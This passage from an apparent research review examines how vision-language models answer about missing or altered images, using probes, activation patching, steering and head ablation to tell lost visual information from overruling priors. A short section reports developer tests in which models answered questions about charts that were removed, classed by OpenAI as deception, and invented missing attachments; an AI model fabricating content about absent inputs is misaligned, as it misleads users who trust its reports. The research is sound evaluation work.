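A better experiment would ask for reasons in both conditions and count refusals separately. A third prompt could say that the image is missing and ask the model to imagine and describe a typical one before answering. If accuracy recovered, the benefit would come from the description and would not depend on the model treating the image as present.

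### Newer models and developers' own tests

OpenAI ran a similar test using questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv benchmark, with the charts removed. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) classifies attempts to answer as deception, although a model could also attempt an answer because it didn't notice that the chart was missing. The table shows how often the models attempted an answer.

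| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following format instructions more strictly. A model told to output only an integer can't report that the chart is missing without breaking that instruction. This explains much of the change, but the rate still rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. The result also supports the simpler explanations of the guessing experiment, because small changes in instructions can greatly change how often a model answers.

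OpenAI's later published tests provide less information about how models respond when an image is missing. The baseline safety section of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes no separate missing-image test. The vision tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover harmful requests that combine text and images.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. The prompts were not limited to images, so these figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

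Other researchers supply an image that cannot support an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Miah, Haque and colleagues found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. Adding a check on whether the image matched the question reduced the rates to 5.9% to 7.2%.

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer only when they had the proper image. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Across ten base models, some trained more than once, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Blank images no longer produced mirages, and most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

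A model that always declined would have a mirage rate of zero, so how often a model wrongly refuses valid images matters too. In four training runs of one model, this rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. General training in refusing questions did not have the same effect, which suggests that the models had to learn to compare the image with the question.

Ahmed and colleagues also explain why ordinary training leaves this problem in place. Training penalises a model when it gives the correct answer a low probability. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores images has an additional average penalty of:

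I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures uncertainty, so the difference is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 95% of the time, the uncertainty without the image is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if both answers are equally likely. The image can remove at most those 0.29 bits, so a model that ignores it does only slightly worse.

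### When an image is present

Inventing an image when none is given does not show that a model ignores the images it does receive. Ordinary training examples include an image, so they do not teach a model to decline when one is missing. A model that uses every picture perfectly could therefore have the same mirage rate as one that ignores them all. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that models never use images.

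Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to find out whether something like a mirage also occurs when an image is present. They ran the same questions with and without the image and sorted the with-image answers into three groups:

- **Mirage-like:** The model gives the same answer both times, in similar words.
- **Not mirage-like:** Without the image, the model says that it cannot answer or is uncertain because the image is missing.
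- **Ambiguous:** The model answers confidently both times, but the answer or the wording changes. The researchers excluded these cases.

To measure how similar two responses were in wording, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in each response and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts. The result is 1 if the responses use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. An answer had to score above 0.7 to count as mirage-like.

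Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label from a model's internal vectors, recorded while the model had the image. To limit the influence of subject matter, they used pairs of answers, one mirage-like and one not, to slightly different wordings of the same question about the same image. The table shows results for probes trained on these pairs from three benchmarks. Random guessing would score 50%.

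| Model | Classifier using only the response's words | Probe on vectors with the image | Probe on the difference between vectors with and without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 64.9% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% | 61.2% | 77.4% |

The probes on the with-image vectors scored only seven to nine points higher than the word classifier, but this still suggests that the vectors carry some information about the label beyond the choice of words. The much higher scores in the last column are less meaningful, because those probes use vectors from the run without the image, which also helps determine the label. If the model's response in that run is that it cannot see an image, the probe may simply detect this.

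The researchers found no sign of the label in the vision encoder. For the paired answers, this result was unavoidable because both answers concern the same image, and an encoder without access to the text produces the same output for both.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from text alone, or it may construct a false image internally and answer from that. They base this on VQA-RAD, where the probes usually worked best and the question text did little to reveal the answer. They present the idea as a hypothesis, and the evidence is thin. None of the probes read the contents of an imagined image, such as the position of a tumour. Probe accuracy also did not improve when the team trained separate probes for questions that seemed to need the image and questions that did not.

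The label can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a model says "no fracture" without an X-ray because most X-rays show none, then examines a real X-ray, finds no fracture and gives the same answer. That answer is labeled mirage-like even though the model used the image. Another model might decline to answer without an X-ray but say "no fracture" for every X-ray it receives. Its answer is not labeled mirage-like, although the content does not depend on what the image shows.

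Showing each model two X-rays, one with a fracture and one without, would tell the models apart. Only the first model's answer would change with the X-ray.

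## Evidence from inside the model on whether visual information is lost or overruled

When a model reports that a five-legged dog in an image has four legs, its internal vectors may still encode the fifth leg. Researchers can check this in open models, whose developers publish the parameters. They mainly use four methods, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

### What each method can establish

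A probe tests whether a model's internal representations contain certain information. It can succeed even if the model never uses that information, and it can fail when the information is present in a form the probe can't detect. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 vision encoders with probes that averaged the vectors from all patches of an image, which can blur information about where things are. Scores near chance therefore show that these probes couldn't recover the information, but don't prove that the encoders lost it.

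Layer-by-layer decoding shows which answer leads at each stage of a model's processing. A model normally converts only the vector from its last layer into scores for words, but researchers can apply the same conversion to earlier layers, as if processing had stopped there. The results depend on which word forms they look for. In the model BLIP-2, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the correct colour ranked about 170th when they searched for one spelling, but about third when they accepted six forms, such as "blue" and "Blue".

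Activation patching tests whether a vector copied from one run (the source) into another (the target) is sufficient to change the answer. The two runs might use different questions about the same blue strawberry. Lietzow and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score:

R = (D after patching − D in the target run) / (D in the source run − D in the target run)

D is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". Suppose D is −4 when the model is asked what colour the strawberry in the image is, and +6 when it is asked what colour strawberries usually are. If copying one vector from the second run into the first raises D to +1, then R is 5/10, or 0.5. The patch has moved D halfway to its value in the second run, and because D is now positive, the model's answer changes from "blue" to "red".

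Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Researchers remove its output, often by setting it to zero, and check whether the model's answer stays the same. A component that normally helps produce the answer can seem unnecessary in this test, because other components may take over when its output is removed.

### What the encoder contains and what the model answers

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on six tasks, including judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The models did much worse than their encoders and often scored near chance.

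The researchers found that probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the visual information did not fade as it passed through the model. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the language part helped more than retraining the encoder or the projection step, which suggests that the language part had the information but did not use it well. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled the answers they gave without images, a sign that they favoured certain options.

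*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar result for the slant of a textured surface. Qwen2.5-VL-3B judged the slant poorly, although the slant could be predicted almost perfectly from the first layer of the model's encoder. A model could not know either the slant or the letter of a multiple-choice option in advance. It can therefore leave visual information unused even when no knowledge of the world overrules it.

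Counting matters more for the five-legged dog. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on pictures of Go boards. It learned to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 black stones in pictures. Its accuracy on pictures was perfect up to that number and zero above it.

The researchers then trained a probe to detect whether each image token contained a black stone. The probe found essentially every stone, even on boards with 120 of them. When the researchers masked up to five of the tokens with stones on boards within the trained range, the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked, so the model uses this information. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model was also more than 70% accurate at identifying whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items, compared with 50%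 for guessing. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model represents the quantity but can't convert it into a number word that it never learned to use for pictures.

The probe detects single stones, and the researchers add up the results, so its success shows that the encoder registers each stone, not that anything in the model represents the total. The comparison task is better evidence that something does. The stones also fitted the image tokens exactly, which should make them easier to register than the squares in the *BaseRSI* grid.

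A test on a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, again used stones aligned with the tokens and found small errors in perception but much larger ones in producing the number word. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) reports that information about number appears early in the encoder, but that weaker models lose much of it in the late layers of the language part. A detail can therefore survive the encoder, as leg counts did in the VLMBias probe, and still be lost before the model answers.

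### A readable answer that the model does not use

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a successful probe can be misleading. Each question paired an image of a marked shape with a second image of four candidates, one of which was an exact copy. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the copy 41% of the time, while a probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer identified the copy 64% of the time.

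A third readout, which compared the image regions directly, was right every time. But the researcher had supplied the shapes' locations, and exact copies have the same pixels, so this readout measured little more than the input. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) had used this kind of comparison to argue that models especially struggle to use the information they encode about shapes without names. With the fairer probe, Zhang found almost the same gap for shapes with and without names.

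Zhang then edited the model's vector. One test removed the signal that the probe was reading, and another amplified it up to fourfold. Neither change moved accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The correct answer was present at the position where the model generates its reply, but the model was not using that signal.

Errors in matching the same part of two different objects have another cause. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 44% of the time, and the probe at the answer position did no better. A readout of the relevant image regions was 16 points more accurate than that probe, so the image tokens held information that never reached the answer.

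Each layer of a model performs attention through several parallel units called attention heads. Zhang had identified 32 heads that compare the two images. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy from 43% to 71%. The model had been missing the comparison step, and repairing it did not require overcoming a prior expectation.

### Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset for *Pixels Versus Priors* to study direct conflicts between a model's knowledge and a picture. They chose objects with a well-known colour, partly from a survey in which people listed the typical features of things, and found photographs of them on white backgrounds. For each object they picked an unlikely colour, clearly different from its usual one. They then outlined the object with software and changed its hue, keeping its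 texture and shading.

The size images pair objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold, such as a fly and a strawberry. The objects are resized so that the fly is larger, and both sit on a dashed line so that the fly doesn't just look closer. The dataset has 575 original and 575 recoloured images for colour, and 877 original and 877 resized images for size.

The researchers asked three models with about 7 billion parameters either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The table shows their accuracy on colour.

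| Model | "This", recoloured image | "Most", original image | "Most", recoloured image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL | 84% | 87% | 47% |
| Janus-Pro | 83% | 85% | 43% |

Recolouring lowered accuracy on the "this" question by at most about four points, and many of the errors involved similar shades, such as gold and orange. Accuracy on the "most" question roughly halved because the models often named the colour in the picture. The pattern was the same for size, where Qwen2-VL's accuracy on "most" questions fell from 97% to 23%.

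Decoding LLaVA-Next layer by layer showed how this happens. When the question was about most strawberries, "red" became more probable in the middle and late layers, but "blue" overtook it in the last few. "Blue" was already ahead by the middle layers when the question was about this strawberry, and it usually stayed ahead, although "red" still rose briefly.

Golovanevsky and colleagues describe a general pattern in which models first favour what they know and later favour the picture. But decoding shows this switch in 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour cases, 25% of Qwen2-VL's and only 11% of Janus-Pro's.

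They also changed the answers directly, with a technique called steering. At a given layer, they took the vector at the end of each question and averaged the difference between the two wordings:

steering vector = average of (vector for "this" − vector for "most")

Adding this vector during a run pushes the model towards answering from the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards answering from its prior knowledge. The table shows how often steering produced the desired answer when the model had not given that answer without steering, averaged over the three models.

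| Property | Towards the picture | Towards knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.5% | 53.4% |
| Size | 74.6% | 41.7% |

For colour, steering towards the picture worked best somewhere between layers 16 and 21, past the middle of these networks. The model must still have access to the visible colour at that point for steering to bring it out. But because the steering vector comes from the difference between two questions, adding it may work much like asking the other question. Steering is therefore a good way to control what a model answers about, but weaker evidence about why a model would give the usual colour when someone asks about the picture.

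### The attention heads that carry requested knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues looked for the components that determine whether a model reports the colour shown in a picture or the object's usual colour. They used the recoloured pictures from Visual CounterFact and varied only the question, asking for the colour "here" or "usually". They analysed only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which numbered between 73 and 212 of 467, depending on the model.

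The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run into the other, at the last position of the question. Most heads had almost no effect, but between 2.5% and 4.8% stood out, mainly in the second half of the network. Some of these work against the copied answer, and those that promote it make up 1.6% to 3.8% of all heads. The researchers removed all the promoting heads together to see which answers depended on them.

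| Model | Heads removed | Knowledge-based answers that changed | Visual answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, a model that had correctly said strawberries are usually red would typically say "blue". Removing the heads one at a time would have hidden much of this effect. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, no single head changed more than 9.4% of the knowledge-based answers, though one head in PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7%.

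Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from knowledge. This contrast partly reflects how they chose the heads, since visual answers also depend on particular heads, though less heavily. When they instead chose heads that responded to a change in the picture, removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of visual answers. In three of the five models, it changed more visual answers than knowledge-based ones.

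The result extends beyond colour. For odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, the heads involved were mostly the same, and removing the promoting heads changed 38% to 59% of knowledge-based answers and 4% to 14% of visual ones. There were only 17 to 33 such pictures per model.

In all of these experiments, the question asked for the knowledge-based answer. Removing the heads made the model worse at giving general knowledge when asked for it, but this is weak evidence about how knowledge gets into an answer when the question is about the picture. A model that says "four" when asked how many legs a pictured five-legged dog has is using knowledge where it should report what the picture shows, and this error might involve entirely different components.

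### When knowledge intrudes on a question about the picture

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied that second kind of mistake. They asked ten models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, for the colour of recoloured objects such as a blue banana. The models scored the visible colour higher than the usual one in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

Probes could read the visible colour from a point only a tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models. The probes' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.03 between cases where the model went on to answer correctly and cases where it didn't. This is strong evidence that the models did not lose the colour before answering.

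The evidence that the prior then overruled it is less direct. In layer-by-layer decoding, the visible colour took the lead on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, but in the failed cases the usual colour was ahead at the end. Across the seven smaller models, the size of the visible colour's lead at the last layer correlated strongly with success (0.85), while the strength of its internal trace did not. But the scores at the last layer determine the model's answer, so the first correlation is close to automatic and doesn't explain why the usual colour won.

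The patching experiment has a similar problem. The researchers took runs with a blue banana and replaced the vectors at one layer with those from a run with a yellow banana. This switched between 60% and 84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, and nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. The result shows that the answer depends on the image tokens at that layer. But the new vectors came from an image of a banana that looks yellow, so a model with no prior would also switch to "yellow".

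Copying only the vector at the last position switched at most 1% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, although Lietzow and colleagues found large effects there. The two findings are compatible because Lietzow and colleagues mostly changed the question rather than the picture, and their effects appeared late in the network. If researchers replace only the last vector at an earlier layer, later layers can still take the original colour from the image tokens.

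Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered three models towards the visible colour, which raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points. That gain came from steering InternVL2 at layer 3. Steering it at layer 26, where the visible colour usually starts to outweigh the expected one, added at most 0.3 points. The researchers suggest that steering has to act before the two colours begin to compete. Early steering might also work by strengthening the representation of the visible colour, which would fit a perceptual bias as well as a judgmental one.

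Combining the two studies would give a more direct test. Researchers could take the cases in which a model calls a blue banana yellow and remove the heads that carry knowledge the model is asked for. If the answer changed to "blue", those heads would also be responsible for knowledge overriding what the image shows, and the visible colour would have been available to the model.

### Which errors look like loss and which like overruling

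Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often a model holds visual evidence for the right answer when it answers wrongly. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe checked whether the image tokens covering an object favoured the right word, such as "yellow", over alternatives such as "red". They found evidence for both the object and the correct property in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

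Some of these detections could be false, so the researchers also blurred or covered the relevant evidence and ran the probe again. This gives a lower limit, assuming that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when it is merely obscured:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − (share where the probe finds nothing) / (share where it finds nothing after obscuring)

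For LLaVA-1.6, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. If that share rises to 69% after obscuring, the lower limit is 1 − 0.156/0.69, or about 77%. The reported limits are 77.5% for LLaVA-1.6 and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not.

These figures make loss of visual information an unlikely explanation for most mistakes about simple properties. They don't show how many of those mistakes involve overruling, because the questions were about ordinary photographs and a model can fail to use visual evidence for other reasons, as in Zhang's matching tasks. Overruling is the most plausible explanation when a model calls a blue banana yellow, because the visible colour can be read from the model's representation and yellow is the usual colour of bananas. But the representation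 may also have shifted towards yellow.

When models miscount legs, it is harder to tell whether the visual information was lost or overruled. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts it had to count was 35% higher when it answered correctly, and Gemma-3-4B's was 20% higher. They then increased attention to those parts, which they located with hand-drawn boxes, in 14 models. Even with the best of 12 settings for each model, accuracy on altered images rose by only 3.3 points on average. Too little attention to the legs therefore seems to explain few of the errors, unless this way of increasing it is too crude.

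A model might detect all five legs but never combine them into a count. It would then answer "four" because it had never worked out "five", rather than because it had overruled it. Layer-by-layer decoding could help to separate the two cases. If "five" was the most likely answer in the middle layers and "four" later replaced it, that would point to overruling. If "five" never became more likely in any layer, the count probably never formed. For the wolf in *BaseRSI*, where extra image tokens corrected the answer, loss of detail is still the better explanation.

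Most of this work uses open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than the leading commercial models. The larger models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested made fewer of these errors. InternVL2 reported the visible colour rather than the usual one in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and 87% with 26 billion. Qwen2-VL did so in 75% of cases with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion. When the 72-billion-parameter model did give the usual colour, its internal trace of the recolouring was about as strong as when it answered correctly.

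## Evidence on whether text changes the image representation itself

When a caption makes a model call a blue car red, the bias is perceptual only if the caption has changed the vectors that represent the car. The caption can change those vectors only if it is an input to the computation that produces them, so whether the bias can be perceptual depends on the model's architecture.

### What the wiring allows

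Most vision encoders receive only pixels, so a caption or question cannot change their output. Text can change the image tokens inside the language model, but usually only if it comes before the image. This is because most models use one-way attention, in which each token draws only on earlier tokens.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, confirmed this in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They swapped one prompt for another of equal length and compared the image tokens. The tokens did not change at any layer when the image came first, but some values changed by up to 155.7 when the prompt came first. Because that number has no natural scale, it shows that the prompt affects the image tokens but not how much the change matters.

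Other designs let text in at different points.

| Design | Example | Can earlier text change the image vectors? | Can later text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder that receives only pixels | Most vision encoders | No | No |
| One-way attention | Qwen3-VL | Yes | No |
| Two-way attention among image tokens only | Gemma 3 | Yes | No |
| Full attention over image and prompt | PaliGemma | The image always comes first | Yes |
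| Separate layers that consult the encoder's output | Llama 3.2 Vision | No | No |

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes one-way attention as the default for image tokens, even though an image has no left-to-right order. In Gemma 3, the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions, but not to later text. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Llama 3.2 Vision has dedicated layers for visual input. The model's text tokens attend directly to the encoder's output, so the sequence contains no image tokens for text to change.

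PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, is the clearest exception. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) explain that they allowed full attention over the image and the prompt so that image tokens could "lookahead" at the task. This may explain a difference that Lietzow and colleagues found between models. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the attention heads that help decide between the visible and the usual colour shift their attention between image and text, whereas in PaliGemma their effect comes mostly from differences in the content they take up. This pattern would appear if the question had already changed the image tokens, although the different content could also come from the text tokens.

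Some models have no separate image encoder, and their language part receives raw image patches. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the early layers of such models resemble the early layers of DINOv2, a network trained only on images. Text that comes before the image can therefore affect visual processing that an encoder would normally finish without any text input. A designer could also let text affect this processing by feeding the question into an encoder.

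Little is public about the wiring of the leading commercial models, so these distinctions apply with confidence only to open ones.

### Moving the text after the image

One-way attention makes a simple test possible. If the image comes first, then at every layer:

image tokens given the image and later text = image tokens given the image alone

Suppose a false caption after a picture of a blue car makes the model say "red". The image tokens are the same as in a run without the caption, so the bias cannot come from them.

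The same reasoning applies when a user disputes an answer the model has already given, as in Islam and colleagues' experiments. If those models use one-way attention and do not process the picture again, the user's claim could not have changed the image tokens, because it came after them.

Text tokens carry some of the visual information, so intact image tokens do not guarantee that all of it is intact. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the picture with noise and copied in the text tokens' vectors from a run with the real picture. The model recovered the correct answer on tasks such as judging spatial relations. A caption after the image could therefore still distort the visual information that later text tokens carry.

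The test also doesn't measure the effect of priors, which can act without a caption. Wang and colleagues identified image tokens that decoded to what a model would expect from its training. When they stopped the model from drawing on these tokens to answer, its answers shifted in the same direction as when they supplied worked examples. Image tokens can apparently carry an expectation that no text supplied. The tokens might represent the legs wrongly, or they might only encode that the animal is a dog, which leads the model to recall the usual number.

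A bias that grows when the text comes before the image is harder to interpret, because order affects answers even when none of the text is false. In multiple-choice tests of seven open models, *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) found that moving the image from the start of the prompt to the end changed 41.0% of answers and lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 52.2%. Putting only a general instruction before the image changed 4.2% of answers and left accuracy almost the same. A fair test would therefore move only the false statement and keep the question and options after the image.

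Phi-3.5 relied more on misleading text when the text came before the image, but Deng and colleagues also saw an increase with unrelated Wikipedia passages. This fits a general preference for earlier material better than it fits the idea that a caption changes the model's representation of the image.

### Putting the question first

Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, moved the question instead of a caption, and also examined the image tokens. They compared the tokens with those for the image alone using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With the question after the image, the average similarity was 0.91, which was below 1 because of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the input. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

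The image tokens' representations became more similar to the question. When the researchers asked whether an adult was chasing a child in one picture, the word they decoded from the image patches changed from "running" to "chase". The model may have searched the picture for a chase, or a word from the question may only have carried over into the image tokens.

Putting the question before the image made the answers worse. On NaturalBench, a test that gives credit only when a model answers every question in a group correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. A further experiment suggests that the changed image tokens were not the cause. When Abhinandan and colleagues kept the question before the image and repeated it afterward, the score recovered to 35.0%, even though the image tokens were exactly the same as in the question-first run.

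The problem lay in the model's access to the question. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions, stopping the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but made almost no difference when it came first. With the question first, then, the model had hardly been using the direct link between question and answer. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) traced the same failure to a narrow band of middle layers.

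Repeating the question also gives a rough estimate of how much the changed image tokens contribute. Compared with asking only after the image, asking both before and after it changes the image tokens and also makes the model read the question twice. On NaturalBench, the two methods scored almost the same. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right pictures, asking twice raised the score from 31.8% to 37.5%. That gain may have come from the changed tokens, the second reading, or both.

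### What a task does to the image tokens

Song and colleagues studied these changes in more detail in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and repeated the main experiments on InternVL3-8B. They gave the models a task and then a picture of two or three coloured shapes. The models had to count the shapes with a certain property, say whether such a shape was present, or identify a shape from its position relative to another. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

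Researchers trained a probe to predict from an object's image tokens whether the task made that object relevant. Its accuracy was near chance (50%) in the earliest layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance throughout when the text before the image was empty, described the shapes in the picture, or described three shapes that were not there. None of these conditions indicated which object was relevant, so chance was the only possible result, but they do confirm that the probe's higher accuracy in the main experiment did not come from the picture alone.

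To find out whether the model uses this signal, Song and colleagues compared the vectors for the same object when it was relevant and when it was not. They averaged the differences to get a "relevance" vector, which they added to the vectors for other objects or subtracted from those for relevant ones. In one example, the model had to count the green shapes in a picture. After they added the relevance vector to the vectors for a blue cross, the model answered "2" instead of "1".

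Such changes produced the intended new answer about 60% of the time in the counting task and nearly always in the other two. Random vectors of the same length did worse. A vector from one task usually worked in the others, but the vector from the position task did not transfer well to counting. Vectors from the simple drawings also worked on 100 photographs.

The experiment shows that changing image tokens can produce a false report, but not that the model came to represent the blue cross as any greener. The added vector seems to mark an object as one that counts, whatever its colour.

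Song and colleagues tested colour and shape separately. To find a direction for "red", they averaged the vectors of all red objects, subtracted the average for all objects and scaled the result to a length of 1. They used pictures without any text for this. Each object covered 16 image tokens, so they measured how strongly its tokens represented red as:

strength of red = (h₁·r₁ + h₂·r₂ + … + h₁₆·r₁₆) / 16

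Here h is the vector of one image token, r is the direction for red at that position, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

The prompts made the features that were really in the picture stand out more clearly. A prompt to focus on shape mainly strengthened each object's own shape, and a prompt to focus on colour mainly strengthened its own colour. When two shapes overlapped, asking about the one in front strengthened both its shape and its colour, though the prompt did not mention colour. Colours and shapes absent from the picture barely changed in that test. In a direct comparison of shape and colour prompts, asking about shape weakened the absent shapes.

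In the freezing experiment, Song and colleagues stopped the relevant object's image tokens from changing after a chosen layer. This weakened the model's preference for that object's colour over the other object's, even when the freezing began in the last layers. The same happened with shape. Later processing of those tokens therefore contributes to the model's confidence. But freezing blocks every later change to the tokens, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the strengthening of colour and shape information.

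Changes to the image representation in late layers may matter less in other models. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* reports that disturbing the image tokens in Gemma 4 12B no longer affects the answer after about layer 23. Chameleon, an older model, finishes using them around layers 8 to 11.

### True and false text before an image

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested whether earlier text makes the image tokens more useful. In attention, each token has a "value", the content it passes to other tokens. Liu and colleagues used the values of LLaVA-OneVision 7B's image tokens to do visual tasks without asking the model for an answer.

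The first task was to outline an object that matched a description, and the true text was a caption. The second was to match points on similar objects in two pictures, and the true text was the object's name. The third was to label the parts of road scenes, and the true text gave the time of day and type of road. The false text named the wrong object or the wrong kind of scene. Higher scores are better.

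| Text before the image | Outlining objects | Matching points | City streets by day | Highways at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 69.7 | 63.4 |
| True | 65.3 | 46.5 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Unrelated | 64.4 | 45.8 | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| False | Not tested | 44.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 |

True text helped most with highways at night, where it raised the score by 4.8 points. The other gains were under one point. False text lowered the scores by 1.2 or 1.3 points and was also worse than unrelated text, so the meaning of the words seems to matter, not just their presence. Most of these differences are small, and Liu and colleagues give no margins of error.

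False text may have lowered the scores by shifting the representation towards what the text said, so that a night scene described as a daytime street became more like a daytime street. The representation might instead have become less clear without moving in any particular direction, and the scores can't distinguish these possibilities. For outlining objects and labelling scenes, true text could also have raised the scores without adding visual detail. The method selects image tokens for these tasks by their similarity to words, and a true description could bring the tokens closer to those words.

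### Whether this counts as a change in seeing

Song and colleagues told the model what to look for and made no false claims about the picture. Their prompts strengthened the features present in the picture and barely strengthened absent ones. This resembles attention, which Pylyshyn does not count as cognitive penetration. On his terms, the experiments show that language can direct a model's processing of an image, but they do not show that a belief about a blue object can make the model represent it as red.

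The opposing view is that attention this selective already changes what the model sees, rather than only directing it to part of a scene. The pixels and the encoder's output stay the same, but the representation of blue becomes stronger, so every later layer that reads the image tokens receives different input. Song and colleagues likewise argue against treating image tokens as a fixed store that the text is only used to query.

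Human experiments offer some support for this view. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites the finding that Russian speakers, whose language has two basic words for blue, are faster at telling those two blues apart. The advantage disappears when they do a verbal task at the same time, which suggests that words influence the comparison as people make it. But a faster response does not show that the colours look different, because the names may only help people decide.

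The review also cites evidence that learning to read reorganises the visual cortex, including its earliest area. The closest equivalent in a model is training. Beyer and colleagues let PaliGemma's encoder keep learning while the whole model trained on captions and questions. Liu and colleagues found that, after such training, the projected output of LLaVA-OneVision's encoder did worse on six visual tasks than the original encoder. Language can therefore influence how a model represents images through training, even when no prompt can reach the encoder.

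The dispute depends partly on whether emphasizing a colour can make the model's representation of it inaccurate. If strengthening the "blue" direction only makes the colour easier for the model to retrieve, its representation of a blue car is still accurate. If that direction also encodes how vivid the blue is, a prompt to focus on colour could make the model represent a pale blue car as a deeper blue. Researchers could test this by showing the model blue shapes of varying vividness, with a prompt about either colour or shape before each picture, and asking it to match each shape to a colour chart. If it chose deeper blues after the colour prompt than after the shape prompt, attention alone would have distorted what it represents.

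Zooming and cropping are a simpler case because they change the input. If a model corrects its count of a dog's legs to five after enlarging them, it has worked from new image tokens, so the correction does not show that its reasoning changed its representation of the original picture. A false hint could still cause an error by leading the model to enlarge the wrong part.

These tools also complicate the order-of-text test. An enlarged crop enters the sequence after the question and the model's own reasoning, so that text can affect the crop's image tokens even though it could not affect the original image's tokens. Researchers need to switch these tools off when they run the test.

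### The missing experiment

The decisive test would be whether falsely describing a blue object as red makes its representation more like that of a red object. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly. Song and colleagues used descriptions of absent shapes as a control for their relevance probe, but they did not report whether the falsely described colours became stronger. Liu and colleagues measured how much false text harmed performance on visual tasks, but not the direction in which it moved the image tokens.

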